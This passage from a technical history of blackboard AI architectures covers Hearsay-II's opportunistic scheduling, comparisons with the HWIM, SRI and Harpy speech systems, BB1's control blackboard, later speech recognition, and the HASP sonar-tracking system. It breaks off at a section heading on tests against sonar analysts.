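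They then switched all the locks off. The speed-up rose to fourteen with no loss of accuracy. Erman and Lesser explain that the triggers already provided much of the protection. If an entry changes after a source has read it, the change will probably trigger that source again, and it will redo its work with the new value. Other sources may also correct the mistake, since the system was built to tolerate mistakes. The simulation used an early version that worked only upwards from the sound, so the exact figures may not apply to the system in the trace.

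The builders concluded that total independence between knowledge sources had not been worth its drawbacks. They wrote later sources using some knowledge of the kind of work the others did, but not their names. They could assume, for example, that other sources would add hypotheses and would not rewrite old ones. They report no serious trouble from this compromise. They may be lenient judges of their own design, but the 1976 rebuilding supports their judgment.

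### The BBN and SRI designs

Two other groups in the ARPA programme let the parts of their systems call one another directly. Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company in Massachusetts, built a travel-planning system called HWIM, short for "Hear What I Mean". The following description of HWIM comes from Erman and colleagues, who built the competing system.

HWIM begins much as Hearsay-II does, working up from the sound to a set of possible words. A control module then calls the grammar and word-matching parts as subroutines, passing each the data it needs. The parts exchange results in formats made for the purpose. The control module contains specific knowledge about each part, whereas Hearsay-II's scheduler uses only the descriptions that the condition programs supply.

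The difference came from how the two groups expected to work. BBN's designers first ran their system with people standing in for unfinished components, then replaced them with programs as they learned what each component had to do. They expected the set of components and the communication between them to be settled by the time everything was a program, which made fixed connections reasonable. The Carnegie-Mellon group correctly expected its knowledge sources to keep changing for as long as the system existed.

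Fixed connections also let BBN write a search strategy for HWIM that provably finds the highest-rated complete sentence first. The strategy relies on the fact that HWIM's word matcher would never rate a predicted word above the best word that the first pass had found in the same place. A system with this guarantee could have stopped at step 25 of the trace. Hearsay-II's scheduler could not rely on such a fact, because it had no specific information about any source, and a new source might have broken the rule. However, a strategy with this guarantee may have to explore many more alternatives before it finishes its first sentence.

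The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) went further towards central control. *The SRI Speech Understanding System* (Walker, 1975) describes an earlier version in which a parser predicts the next word and calls a small program, specific to that word, to test the prediction against the sound. In the later design, described in *Procedures for Integrating Knowledge in a Speech Understanding System* (Walker, Paxton and colleagues, 1977), the language definition combines grammar, meaning and the course of the conversation at the level of the phrase. Each rule for building a phrase includes procedures that work out the phrase's properties and rate it, and these procedures can call any knowledge source in the system.

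SRI's designers believed that the sources had "a large potential for mutual guidance" that indirect communication would waste. A rule that has just built a phrase can send a precise query to the part that handles meaning and use the answer at once. On a blackboard, the rule would have to write the phrase, and a suitable source might not run soon. Paxton and Robinson (1975), in *System Integration and Control in a Speech Understanding System*, give another reason: a language definition makes the interactions between kinds of knowledge easy to see.

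Erman and Lesser claim nearly the same advantage for the opposite design, which they say is easy to understand and modify because all the sources interact in one uniform way. Both claims can be right, since they apply to different readers. Someone who wants to know how grammar and meaning affect each other in SRI's system can read the rule where they meet. Hearsay-II has no such rule, and the answer depends on which sources respond to which entries. Someone who wants to add a source to Hearsay-II needs to read very little, while adding one to SRI's system means finding every rule that ought to call it.

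SRI's control module still stored every word and phrase hypothesis in one shared structure, which Erman and colleagues compare to a blackboard with only the word and phrase levels. This structure kept the system from doing the same work twice and helped it detect when two growing phrases met, as "are any" and "any by Feigenbaum and Feldman" did. Unlike with a full blackboard, the SRI designers did not use it to pass messages.

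No experiment isolates the effect of how a system's parts communicated. HWIM had a different task and a much less restrictive grammar than Hearsay-II, and SRI tested its system only with a simulated word recogniser, so differences in accuracy could have many other causes.

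## Control: choosing what to do next

Hearsay-II's scheduler had to compare programs by many people, including some that nobody had written yet, without the built-in knowledge of each part that BBN's control module had.

The system could run only a small share of the programs it triggered. In the grammar for the abstracts task, an average of 17 words can follow any given word, so there are very roughly 1.4 million six-word sentences that begin with "are". A program that works down from the grammar to the sound would have to test a large part of them. Working up from the sound also produces too many hypotheses, since dozens of words match almost any stretch of the recording, and every new hypothesis can trigger programs that add more. Erman and colleagues concluded that neither direction is workable unless the system runs only a limited subset of the programs it triggers.

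Order matters even with only a few actions to choose from. In *The control of reasoning under uncertainty*, Cohen gives a medical example in which a $10 test shows whether a patient has disease X and a $100 test shows whether the patient has disease Y. If the patient has X, starting with the cheap test costs $10, while starting with the expensive one costs $110. If the patient has Y, starting with the cheap test costs $10 more, which Cohen considers the price of a chance to save $100. He treats uncertainty as mainly a problem of control: an uncertain program should choose actions that could make it more certain, and should never take one that could not change its belief in any hypothesis.

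### The scheduler's cycle

Hearsay-II used opportunistic control, which means that it chose each step from the current state of the solution instead of following a fixed order.

At the start of each cycle, the scheduler recalculates the priority of every waiting condition and action program and runs the one with the highest priority. When an action program changes the blackboard, the blackboard monitor queues the condition programs that the change triggers. The monitor also updates a summary of the overall state of the solution, which the scheduler uses in the next cycle.

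An action's priority depends on this summary and on the action's stimulus and response frames, which describe what triggered it and what it is likely to write. The summary records the credibility and duration of the best hypotheses at each level and in each stretch of time, and how much computing the system has done since it found them. If a highly rated word stays on the blackboard for a long time without becoming part of a longer phrase, the scheduler reduces the confidence it assigns to that word.

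Cohen sorts the scheduler's preferences into five criteria. The scheduler favoured reliable sources that needed little computation, actions that started from well-rated hypotheses, and actions that met a goal on the blackboard. It also favoured work at the higher levels of the blackboard, so that the system moved on to phrases instead of producing more words for the same stretch of sound. Finally, it compared actions that would produce the same result, because once one had run, the others were unnecessary.

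The scheduler also gave credit for length, which is why it pursued "Feigenbaum" (rated 80, and 78 hundredths of a second long) ahead of "Reddy" (rated 85, and 26 hundredths long). Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the priority was the rating plus a bonus of *w* points for each hundredth of a second:

- "Feigenbaum": 80 + 78*w*
- "Reddy": 85 + 26*w*

"Feigenbaum" scores higher whenever *w* is more than about 0.1, which is one rating point per tenth of a second. With *w* at 0.2, the scores are 95.6 and 90.2. The real calculation had many more terms, but even a small credit for length reverses the order. Crediting length makes sense because a long word is less likely to match the sound by accident, and it leaves less of the recording to explain.

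The same calculation also adjusted the breadth of the search. The four phrases that began with "by", "about", "cite" and "not" were nearly tied, so the actions that would extend them had similar priorities and ran close together. The system put off choosing among them until it had evidence about the preceding word. When one hypothesis was well ahead, the scheduler concentrated on it. The programmers did not have to write a separate rule for switching between broad and narrow search.

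### Policy sources and tuning

The scheduler chooses among the waiting actions, while the policy sources affect how many there are. One sets goals for the number of words, and the other for the number of starting fragments. Both can act again if the search stagnates, either because no waiting action has a high enough priority or because the solution has not improved over the last several steps. The word source then releases candidates that it had kept in its own memory. The source that builds fragments can break up existing ones or bring back some that it had discarded for their low ratings. The search can therefore reconsider a correct word that did poorly in the first pass. Cohen notes that the system also lowered its thresholds when no waiting action met them, since a fixed threshold is a guess that will sometimes be too strict.

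The programmers set the rest by hand. They gave high priorities to sources that build and parse starting fragments, and lower ones to sources that lengthen phrases, so that the system would collect several good fragments before extending any. They chose the values by watching training runs and kept them fixed during tests.

Cohen points out that all control went through one complex equation, so it was hard to work out the strategy from the parameter settings, or to predict how a change to one parameter would interact with the others. In a 1977 passage that Cohen quotes, Frederick Hayes-Roth and Lesser, two of the system's designers, wrote after a lot of tuning that it "seems clearly impossible to determine what optimal values are".

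### When to stop

The first complete sentence might not be the best, so the stopping source discarded only the unfinished phrases that could no longer beat it. A made-up formula shows how "are Reddy" could survive this test. Suppose that a phrase's rating is the average of its words' ratings, weighted by length. In the traced example, the complete sentence was rated 85, while "are Reddy" was rated 91 and covered the first 0.52 seconds. For the remaining sound, the blackboard already held "by" at 80 and "Feigenbaum and Feldman" at 85. Combining all three gives a rating of about 86, so "are Reddy" survives. The grammar does not allow "by" after "are Reddy", but the estimate uses only ratings and times, which makes it quick to compute and slightly too high.

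The search in the traced sentence ended in stagnation, but a search could also end when the system reached its limit on time or memory. The programmers set this limit from the system's past performance on sentences of similar length with the same vocabulary and grammar. When the system reached the limit, the stopping source picked several of the highest-rated phrases, preferring long ones that overlapped little, and another source built the most consistent interpretation it could from them. The system could therefore answer a question even when it had recovered only parts of the sentence.

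BBN's guaranteed search strategy, called shortfall density scoring, did not require a judgment about when to stop. The first pass set a reliable upper limit on the rating of any word, and the strategy ranked phrases by how far they fell below that limit relative to their length.

Hearsay-II had no such ceiling, so its heuristic could stop too soon and miss a better sentence. But BBN's guarantee required a longer search. A short phrase has had little chance to fall below the ceiling, so many short wrong phrases can look as good as a long correct one, and the search has to work through them. Erman and colleagues describe this as a more conservative, breadth-first search, and argue that even where a designer can have the guarantee, it may not be worth the additional work. The guarantee also covers only finding the highest-rated sentence, so if a wrong sentence has the highest rating, BBN's strategy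 will choose it.

### Experiments on opportunistic control

In one experiment, Frederick Hayes-Roth and Lesser compared Hearsay-II's opportunistic scheduler with a version of the system that did not order its work. That version ran every waiting condition program, then every action program these had queued, then repeated the process. On the same utterances, the opportunistic version got 29 percent of sentences wrong and the unordered version 48 percent. A sentence counted as wrong unless it was correct word for word. The opportunistic version also took less than half the processing time.

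The unordered version did not skip any action that could have led to the right answer, so it probably made more errors because it ran out of time or memory first, though Erman and colleagues do not say so. If that is right, the accuracy gap depends partly on how much computing the experimenters allowed, and a larger allowance would have narrowed it.

A second experiment tested where to begin the search. The usual strategy, which the designers called island-driving, started from the best fragments anywhere in the utterance and extended them in both directions. The alternative started from single words at the beginning and worked from left to right. Island-driving had an error rate of 33 percent, against 53 percent for left-to-right search, and used 70 percent as much processing time on the utterances that both versions recognised correctly.

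The SRI and BBN groups ran similar experiments and found the opposite, that island-driving was inferior to some forms of left-to-right search. Erman and colleagues think the results differed because SRI and BBN started from single words, while Hearsay-II started from sequences of several words, which had much more reliable ratings. Island-driving from single words also did worse when the Carnegie-Mellon group tried it. This explanation is convincing, but it makes the second experiment harder to interpret, because its two strategies differed both in where they began and in whether they began with one word or several. Some of the 20-point gap may come from the better starting fragments rather than the freedom to start anywhere.

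Reliability also explains why opportunism did harm at the lower levels, where the designers eventually abandoned it. Earlier versions passed each interesting segment, syllable or word to the next level as soon as it appeared. The bottom-up word hypotheses included only about 75 percent of the words spoken. A correct word ranked, on average, between fourth and fifth against the 20 or so incorrect words that overlapped it in time, so a scheduler that concentrated on the top-ranked word at each point would usually pursue a wrong one.

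They also tested the scheduler on harder tasks, using 34 sentences. When they increased the vocabulary from 250 to 1,011 words under the same kind of grammar, the average processing time for correctly understood sentences doubled, and the number of sentences with semantic errors rose from two to four. Loosening the grammar hurt performance more than enlarging the vocabulary. With only 250 words but a looser grammar, the time roughly tripled and the system misunderstood seven sentences. The scheduler searched more widely when uncertainty was greater, but this did not fully make up for the missing constraints.

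Erman and colleagues warn that these experiments used different vocabularies, grammars, test sentences and versions of the system. The two error rates within an experiment can be compared, but the 29 percent in one experiment cannot be compared with the 33 percent in another.

### Putting control decisions on a blackboard

Hearsay-II's control strategy was spread across an equation, its parameters and a few policy knowledge sources. Later designers wrote their systems' strategies on a blackboard, where knowledge sources could change them and people could read them.

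Barbara Hayes-Roth and Frederick Hayes-Roth took a step in this direction with the Opportunistic Planning Model (OPM), which applied the Hearsay-II design to planning a set of errands. Its blackboard had five planes. The plan plane holds the plan, from intended outcomes down to individual operations. The plan-abstraction plane holds general intentions and strategies, and the knowledge-base plane holds facts such as which errands are close together. The meta-plan plane holds decisions about how to approach the problem, including the criteria for judging a plan. The executive plane holds priorities, the current focus and the schedule, which Hearsay-II had left to its scheduler. Another successor, Hearsay-III, had one blackboard for interpreting the problem and a second for scheduling decisions.

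In 1985 Barbara Hayes-Roth proposed a general design of this kind, called BB1. It has a domain blackboard for the problem and a control blackboard for the plan of work. Control knowledge sources write on the control blackboard, and their actions wait in the same queue as all other actions. On each cycle, BB1 runs the chosen action, adds newly triggered actions to the queue, rates everything in the queue against the current control plan, and picks the highest-rated action to run next. If the action that just ran changed the control plan, the ratings follow the new plan.

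The largest application was PROTEAN, which models the three-dimensional shape of a protein from biochemical constraints. Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, trace its work on part of a protein called the lac repressor. PROTEAN fixes one helix (a coiled section of the protein), positions other pieces against it, and can then fit two of those pieces to each other. Its control blackboard holds broad strategies, such as assembling one partial arrangement step by step, and narrower entries called foci. A focus names a kind of action to favour, such as positioning long, inflexible pieces that have strong constraints. The scheduler rates each waiting action by how well it matches the active foci.

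At cycle 27, the action with the highest priority, 196, was to fit helices 2 and 3 to each other. It could not run because helix 3 did not have a position yet, so the scheduler ran the best action that could, which had a priority of 92:

| Cycle | What PROTEAN did | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Positioned helix 2 against helix 1 | protein |
| 28 | Added a focus on reducing helix 2's possible locations | control |
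| 29 | Added a focus on getting helix 3 into position | control |
| 30 | Positioned helix 3 against helix 1 | protein |
| 31 | Removed the focus on helix 3 | control |
| 32 | Reduced helix 2's possible locations by sampling them | protein |
| 33 | Removed the focus on helix 2 | control |
| 34 | Fitted helices 2 and 3 to each other | protein |

Two events triggered the new foci. Positioning helix 2 had left it with too many possible locations to manage, so one control source called for reducing that number. The blocked action at 196 triggered another control source, which looked up the missing precondition and posted a focus on meeting it. Working backwards from a desirable action to the steps that would make it possible is goal-directed control. Erman and Lesser had wanted Hearsay-II to have a separate kind of entry for such requests, and BB1's foci serve that purpose.

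Corkill, Lesser and Hudlicka had already built goal-directed control into a vehicle-tracking system in 1982. According to Johnson and Hayes-Roth, that system worked from a goal whenever it could generate one and otherwise reacted to new data. In BB1, a goal is one focus among several. On cycle 30, the scheduler rated every waiting action against all five active foci, so an urgent need elsewhere could outweigh a goal.

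When Johnson and Hayes-Roth wrote, BB1's goal-directed control was still incomplete. It could unblock an action already in the queue. They had designed, but not implemented, a control source for cases where no waiting action fits an important focus. It would find the knowledge sources that could supply such an action and work out how to trigger them.

Cohen calls BB1's separation of the two blackboards elegant and its plans easy to read and explain. A researcher can find out from the control blackboard why PROTEAN positioned helix 3 at cycle 30. To explain a similar choice in Hearsay-II, the researcher would have to reconstruct the priorities of perhaps 200 waiting programs.

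### The cost of deciding

Half of the cycles in the table went to control. The share was much higher at the start of the same run, when PROTEAN spent eight of the first nine cycles setting up and updating the plan. Only the remaining cycle worked on the protein, by creating an empty arrangement.

Cycles are a poor measure of computing, however, because adding a focus may take far less of it than positioning a helix. Garvey, Cornelius and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Computational Costs Versus Benefits of Control Reasoning*, instead measured how long PROTEAN took to solve the problem with different control knowledge, breaking the total time down into its components. They concluded that control reasoning was worthwhile, and Johnson and Hayes-Roth cite their work as evidence that such reasoning saves more computing than it uses.

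This is better evidence than a working demonstration, because the experimenters changed only the control knowledge. But it comes from a single application, and from the laboratory that built BB1. PROTEAN is also a favourable case. Positioning one piece of a protein can produce an enormous set of possible locations, so a badly chosen action wastes a lot of computing. A program whose actions take little computing has less to gain from planning them.

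Horvitz and Breese (1990) later treated this trade-off as a problem in its own right in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*. They argue that metareasoning, which is reasoning about how to solve a problem, can greatly increase the value of a computation, but that any resources used for it are unavailable for carrying out the solution, so a designer has to work out how to divide them.

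Deliberating before each action saves time only if it cuts the number of actions enough to make up for the time spent choosing. Suppose all actions take equally long, and compare a program that deliberates with one that spends no time choosing. If each choice takes a quarter as long as an action, the first program breaks even when it takes a fifth fewer actions. If each choice takes as long as an action, it has to take half as many actions to break even.

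## Hearsay-II compared with Harpy

Harpy was the other speech system that Carnegie-Mellon finished in 1976. Its builders, Bruce Lowerre and Raj Reddy, worked out nearly everything in advance, so that a fairly simple program only had to compare the recording with the result. Harpy had the same vocabulary and grammar as Hearsay-II, and identical programs for measuring the sound and cutting it into segments, so comparing the two systems is the nearest thing to a controlled test of the blackboard design.

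### The 1976 results

Erman and colleagues reproduce the following figures from a 1979 review of the ARPA programme. The branching factor is the average number of words the grammar allows at each point in a sentence, so a higher number means a harder task. The last column gives millions of computer instructions per second of speech.

| System | Speakers | Test sentences | Branching factor | Semantic error | Computing |
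|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 5 | 184 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 1 | 22 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (BBN) | 3 | 124 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 1 | 54 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy was the only system that clearly met the 1971 goals, and it used about a tenth of the computing they allowed. Hearsay-II came close. With the easier grammar, it kept semantic error below the 10 percent limit and stayed well within the limit of 300 million instructions, but with only one speaker, where the goals required many. With the harder grammar, its error rate nearly tripled.

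Hearsay-II's 9 percent error rate comes from two mistakes in 22 sentences, and a third would have raised it to 14 percent, over the limit. The 95 percent confidence interval for its true error rate is about 1 to 29 percent. Harpy's 5 percent comes from about nine mistakes in 184 sentences, which gives an interval of roughly 2 to 9 percent. On these figures alone, Hearsay-II could have been as accurate as Harpy.

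Other figures make that unlikely. Reddy reports that Hearsay-II, using the easier grammar, had a semantic error of 16 percent on about 100 sentences from its training data, where a system ought to do well. The word-for-word results support the same conclusion. In late 1976, after three more months of small improvements, Hearsay-II got 19 percent of sentences wrong by that measure on 23 new sentences. The programme's steering committee, in *Speech understanding systems* (1977), put Harpy's sentence accuracy at 91 percent.

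The gap in computing is too large to be explained by the choice of sentences. Harpy used a third as much computing as Hearsay-II in the official results, and Reddy estimates that Hearsay-II ran 2 to 20 times slower.

Erman and colleagues consider the Harpy and Hearsay-II results directly comparable because the two systems worked on the same tasks and test data. That is fair for the easier grammar, although nobody reports how Harpy did on the 22 sentences used to test Hearsay-II. There is no Harpy result for the harder grammar. The other two systems are much harder to compare with them. HWIM was a travel-planning system whose grammar allowed about six times as many words at each point. The System Development Corporation (SDC), another contractor, built a system for retrieving data. Both groups tested their systems without the 20 training sentences per speaker that the Carnegie-Mellon systems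 had. HWIM's 56 percent is therefore weak evidence about the merits of BBN's design.

Even the branching factors differ between sources. Erman and Lesser reported an average of 17 words for the easier grammar, while the designers' own results table lists 10 for the grammar and 40 for the test sentences. The averages were presumably calculated differently, so the numbers are useful only for comparing systems within one table.

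### One network, searched from left to right

Harpy descended from Dragon, a system that James Baker demonstrated at Carnegie-Mellon in April 1974. Dragon represented all the sentences it could recognise as one network of states, and used a Markov model, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. It followed every path through the network in parallel. Over a wide range of tasks, Dragon got 51 percent of sentences wrong and Hearsay-I got 69 percent wrong, but Dragon ran five to ten times slower. To build Harpy, Lowerre kept the single network, dropped the transition probabilities, and found a way to avoid following most of the paths.

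A program called the knowledge compiler built the network before anyone spoke. Erman and colleagues illustrate it with a grammar that allows six sentences, among them "please help me" and "please show us everything". The compiler first turned the grammar into a network of words, with "please" at the start and branches to "help" and "show". It then replaced each word with a copy of its pronunciation graph, a small network of the ways people say that word. Where two words met, it applied rules for how speakers blur one word into the next. For the 1,011-word task, the network had 15,000 nodes and took 13 hours to compile on a PDP-10, a large computer of the time.

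The compiler copied words freely, which Hearsay-II's designers had tried hard to avoid. In the tiny grammar, "me" needs one copy after "help" and another after "show", because a shared copy would also allow "please help me everything". To keep the real network small, the compiler merged some parts anyway, which lost a little of the grammar. But the copying took computation only once, at compile time.

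Every path from the start of the network to the end represents one permitted utterance, so recognising a sentence means finding the path that best matches the recording. Harpy worked through the segments of sound in order, keeping a set of active nodes, each with the score of the best path leading to it. It matched each new segment against every node that could follow an active one and added the result to the path's score. If two paths reached the same node, it kept only the better one, because whatever came next would add the same amount to both. It therefore never had to track more than 15,000 paths, one per node, although the grammar allows millions of sentences.

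Harpy then discarded every path whose score fell too far below the best. This is beam search, and the permitted gap is the beam width. Suppose the width is 15 points, to use invented numbers. If the best path scores 200 and the others score 190, 187 and 160, Harpy discards only the path scoring 160. If a noisy stretch leaves twenty paths between 186 and 200, it keeps all twenty. Like Hearsay-II's search, Harpy's widened when the evidence was unclear and narrowed when it was clear, but it did so without a scheduler. Harpy typically had to match only about 3 percent of the nodes, or around 450.

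Harpy did not have to commit early to a promising word. If a correct word at first scored lower than its rival, as "any" did in Hearsay-II's traced sentence, the path through it could trail for half a second and still finish with the best score, as long as it stayed inside the beam.

### Why Harpy did better

Erman and colleagues could not determine exactly why Harpy was more accurate, but they thought three causes most likely.

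The breadth of the search is the cause that plainly concerns architecture. The overhead of each step limited Hearsay-II to relatively few alternatives, so it had to drop some on thin evidence, and sometimes it dropped the right one. Harpy's steps took little enough computation that Lowerre could deliberately set a wide beam, so that a path could survive several badly matching segments.

Harpy also had better rules for how sounds blur between words. Erman and colleagues call this an accident of the two systems' histories and see no major obstacle to using the same rules in Hearsay-II. They may well be right, but they report no experiment that tried it.

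Their remaining explanation is that Harpy's builders had debugged and tuned it far more. The architecture was partly responsible for this. Harpy's test runs needed less computing, so its builders could do more of them. They had also fixed its structure earlier, whereas the Carnegie-Mellon group assembled Hearsay-II's final knowledge sources only in August 1976, a month before the official tests. The blackboard made it possible to replace knowledge sources that late, but doing so left little time for tuning.

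It is unknown how much of the lead came from the word-boundary rules. More generally, Johnstone argues in a later study of these systems, *The Effects of Word Boundary Ambiguity on Lexical Access* (1989), that performance figures alone show little about which components of a system are strong or weak.

### Interpreted and compiled knowledge

Hearsay-II used its knowledge interpretively, meaning that it chose each action while it ran. After its defeat by Harpy, its designers, Erman and colleagues, argued more generally that this approach is worth the overhead when nobody has an adequate explicit algorithm for the task. Once someone finds one, a programmer can compile it and run it directly, with equal or better results. Erman and colleagues accepted that this had already happened for spoken sentences with a restricted vocabulary and grammar.

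On this view, a blackboard system is most useful while people are still working out how to solve a problem, which fits Erman's later remark that prototypes drop their blackboards. Reddy made a related point in his opening talk at a 1979 meeting. According to the summary in *Workshop on Control Structures and Knowledge Representation for Image and Speech Understanding* (Rosenfeld and Weszka, 1979), knowledge reduces the need for search, and "search can compensate for a lack of knowledge". Like every system of its day, Harpy had weak evidence about the sounds, and it made up for this by searching more.

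But the Hearsay-II group thought Harpy's advantage would not last on harder tasks. Developers had to encode every kind of knowledge in the network in one highly stylised form, and each new kind was hard to fit in. As the language became more complex, the network also grew very large and took very long to compile. Reddy adds that Harpy depended on speakers keeping to a predefined language, while his group designed Hearsay-II to respond sensibly even when they did not.

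Harpy's supporters answered that they had already built in the word-boundary rules and the expected length of each segment, and that computer memory was getting cheaper. Reddy's group was also building Locust, a version of Harpy that kept its network on secondary storage and fetched pieces as it needed them. Locust ran the 1,011-word task on a minicomputer about as fast and as accurately as Harpy did on an older model of the PDP-10. Reddy conceded that vocabularies above 10,000 words would be difficult for the existing design, though he did not think the difficulty insurmountable.

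In 1980 the claim about harder tasks was a forecast, and Hearsay-II's results did little to support it. Hearsay-II's 26 percent error on the looser grammar showed that it, too, relied heavily on tight constraints.

Johnstone's experiments show how much those constraints mattered. She took 115 test sentences, transcribed their sounds correctly into fairly broad classes, and counted the ways of dividing each into words from a dictionary. For 71 of the sentences there were more than 10 million. Even exact transcription does not settle whether someone said "Tom eats" or "Tom meets". She concluded that Hearsay-II's strategy of working outwards from islands was "highly inappropriate" for this search, although the Hearsay-II group's own experiment had favoured it, and that beam search works only under certain conditions. Both systems had avoided most of the problem by using a grammar that ruled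 out nearly every combination of words.

### Speech recognition after 1976

The field followed Dragon and Harpy, but made one large change by having programs learn the network's contents from recordings. At the 1979 workshop Baker argued that Markov models were easy to build and train, and cited an IBM system that recognised 95 percent of individual words on a 250-word task. Researchers call these models hidden Markov models because the program observes only the sound and must infer the states behind it. The Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* contrasts Dragon's use of them with the traditional rule-based methods of the time.

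Training replaced work that specialists had done by hand. Johnstone describes how Kai-Fu Lee improved Sphinx, a system of the late 1980s built on hidden Markov models. Small words such as "a" and "the" caused about half of its errors when it ran without a grammar. Lee trained separate models for the sounds in 42 common words instead of writing rules about how people pronounce them, and accuracy without a grammar rose from 45.3 to 53.4 percent of words.

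Neural networks then replaced the parts of these systems one by one. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) traces the path from statistical models of sound inside hidden Markov models, through hybrids that used neural networks for the sound, to the now dominant end-to-end networks, which learn to turn speech directly into text. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems on 12 collections of speech. The systems with the lowest average word error rates used a Conformer, a type of neural network, to encode the sound and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as the decoder that writes out the words. Simpler decoders were faster and better suited to long recordings.

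*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) sorts current speech recognisers into three generations. Wav2Vec2 converts sound to letters without a language model. Whisper has a decoder that learned the patterns of language from 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. The newest systems feed an encoded version of the sound into a complete language model already trained on text.

This history favours Harpy on the main point. Successful recognisers hold their knowledge in one structure built before anyone speaks, and many still use a beam search to find the best sentence. Lowerre also took a first step towards learning from data. His thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976), describes semi-automatic ways of deriving pronunciations and sound templates from training recordings.

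The Hearsay-II designers were also right to expect that less restricted speech would need richer knowledge than a hand-built network could easily hold. Attaching a language model to the recogniser is one way to supply that knowledge. The designers did not foresee that a single network could learn it without anyone writing it down. Whether to merge the language model with the recogniser or keep them separate and combine their outputs is still an open question, which *LLMs and Speech* (2026) examines.

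Speech also had advantages that many problems lack. People could collect enormous numbers of recordings with correct transcripts, which made every mistake easy to count. When there are few solved examples, or the relevant facts arrive only while the program is working, nobody can prepare the whole answer in advance, so Erman and colleagues' argument for choosing each step as the evidence comes in still applies.

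## Blackboard systems outside speech, and why so few were used

Tracking ships by their sound is a problem of this kind. Ships enter and leave the area, storms and currents shift their routes, and the submarines of most interest are very quiet. In 1972 ARPA, which was already sponsoring the speech programme, asked researchers at Stanford whether artificial intelligence could help interpret the output of a large system of underwater microphones. Conventional statistical methods would have needed an impractical amount of computing.

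The classified project produced HASP, which the group finished in 1975, and SIAP, which extended it until 1980. Nii, Feigenbaum and colleagues recall in *Signal-to-Symbol Transformation* (1982) that they spent the first year learning that the method used in DENDRAL, an earlier successful Stanford program, did not fit. DENDRAL worked out the structure of molecules by systematically generating candidates and pruning them, but nobody could write a procedure that generated every possible ocean scene. The group then recognised that Hearsay-II's framework was the right one and spent the following years adapting it.

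### From sound to ships

Arrays of underwater microphones monitor a region of ocean from its edges. Each array separates sound by direction, dividing the water into wedge-shaped sectors. Ideally, the sound from each sector would come from one ship, but one ship's sound often spreads across several sectors, and several ships may be in the same one. Propellers, shafts and engines hum at steady frequencies and their multiples. On a sonogram, a chart of frequency over time, each steady tone appears as a vertical line.

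A sonar analyst has to work out which lines belong to the same ship and what class of ship it is. Skilled analysts do both at once, because a guess about the class suggests which other lines to look for. A pipeline that separated the ships before classifying them could not use those guesses to find more lines.

HASP's blackboard had levels for each stage of the interpretation. This table follows part of one example, in which plant names stand for classes of vessel:

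| Level | What an entry describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel | a ship, with its class, position, speed and course | Vessel-1, perhaps a Cherry |
| Source | a noisy part of a ship | Source-1, perhaps a Cherry's propeller; Source-5, perhaps a Cherry's shaft |
| Harmonic set | a basic frequency and its multiples | Harmonic-1; Harmonic-5 |
| Line | a tone that persists over time | Lines 1, 2, 6 and 12; Line-25 |
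| Segment | a short stretch of a line | a newly reported segment |

In the example, a new segment matched no earlier line, so the program made it a new line, then a new harmonic set, then a new source, Source-5. A knowledge source that looks for known mechanical ratios found one between Source-5 and Source-1, which was already on the board. Since a ship's shaft and propeller turn at related speeds, the program assigned both sources to Vessel-1. It then raised the weight for the Cherry class to 8.4, ahead of Iris at 6.9, Tulip at 6.2 and Poppy at 4.8. The weights are an informal measure of confidence and do not add up to a fixed total.

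HASP kept the four classes as a weighted list inside a single entry, whereas Hearsay-II would have written four competing hypotheses. HASP's whole network of entries was called the "current best hypothesis". This kept the board small, and an analyst could read it as a picture of the sea. The program kept several answers to what Vessel-1 was, but only one answer to which sounds belonged to it, with a confidence of 0.5 and no rival grouping.

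HASP also had to interpret ocean data that kept arriving, in summaries that each covered five minutes, whereas Hearsay-II could wait until a spoken sentence was over. The program stamped its conclusions with the time and added a new stamp only when a value changed. It could therefore apply common-sense rules about continuity. For example, if a new segment matched an earlier line whose source had fallen silent less than 30 minutes before, the program used a rule to conclude with a confidence of 0.5 that the same source had come back.

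### Expectations and outside reports

Most of HASP's inferences ran upwards from the data, but some ran downwards, from a hypothesis to the data it predicted. Once the program had evidence that Vessel-1 was a Cherry, it could look up a stored description of how a Cherry should sound. The description included an acoustic property of the shaft, which the program had already observed, and a matching property of the propeller, which it had not. The program added the propeller property to a "problem list" as something to expect, and observing it later would strengthen the case for Cherry. The list also held a prediction of Vessel-1's position at the next interval, based on its course and speed.

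HASP also formed expectations from the intelligence reports and reports from other arrays that analysts routinely received. In the example, a report said that a Rose-class vessel was due in the area, so the program put the expected sound of a Rose on the problem list. If a matching sound source appeared, the program would call the knowledge source that had posted the report and start looking for the other sounds a Rose makes.

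Expectations reduce the work, since checking for one tone takes much less computing than searching every frequency in every direction. But Nii and colleagues warn that a program that works from expectations is prone to "finding what is being looked for", and they recommend strong checks on any conclusion reached this way. HASP could also treat repeated failures to confirm its predictions as a sign that its current best hypothesis was probably wrong somewhere.

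### Control by events

Hearsay-II's scheduler rated every waiting program and ran the highest-rated one. HASP instead had three layers of knowledge sources. Specialists in the bottom layer made inferences about lines, sources and vessels. Two "activators" in the middle layer chose which specialists to call. A strategy knowledge source at the top assessed how accurate the current hypothesis was and which part of it needed attention.

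The program began each cycle by checking the clock for specialists due to be called. A specialist could ask to be called back at a set time, because some ships' sounds take hours to show a pattern. One activator then checked whether any new event settled an item on the problem list. The other picked a recent change on the board and called the specialists for that type of change, starting with the most specialised, which the designers assumed to be the most accurate. The cycle ended when no events were left.

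HASP therefore chose an event first, and the event largely determined which programs ran. This took much less work than comparing 200 waiting programs, and its strategy was a set of rules that a person could read and edit. But the specialists lost some independence. The activators had to specify which specialists handled which events, so a programmer who added a specialist might also have to change the control rules. HASP still met Corkill's requirement that the control component should not need the specialists' expertise, but only loosely.

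It was harder to give the analysts explanations that satisfied them. The program worked on all the ships at once, but the analysts wanted to see the reasoning for one ship at a time, and only the important steps. The group had to write another knowledge source that searched the program's history and rearranged it.

### Tests against sonar analysts

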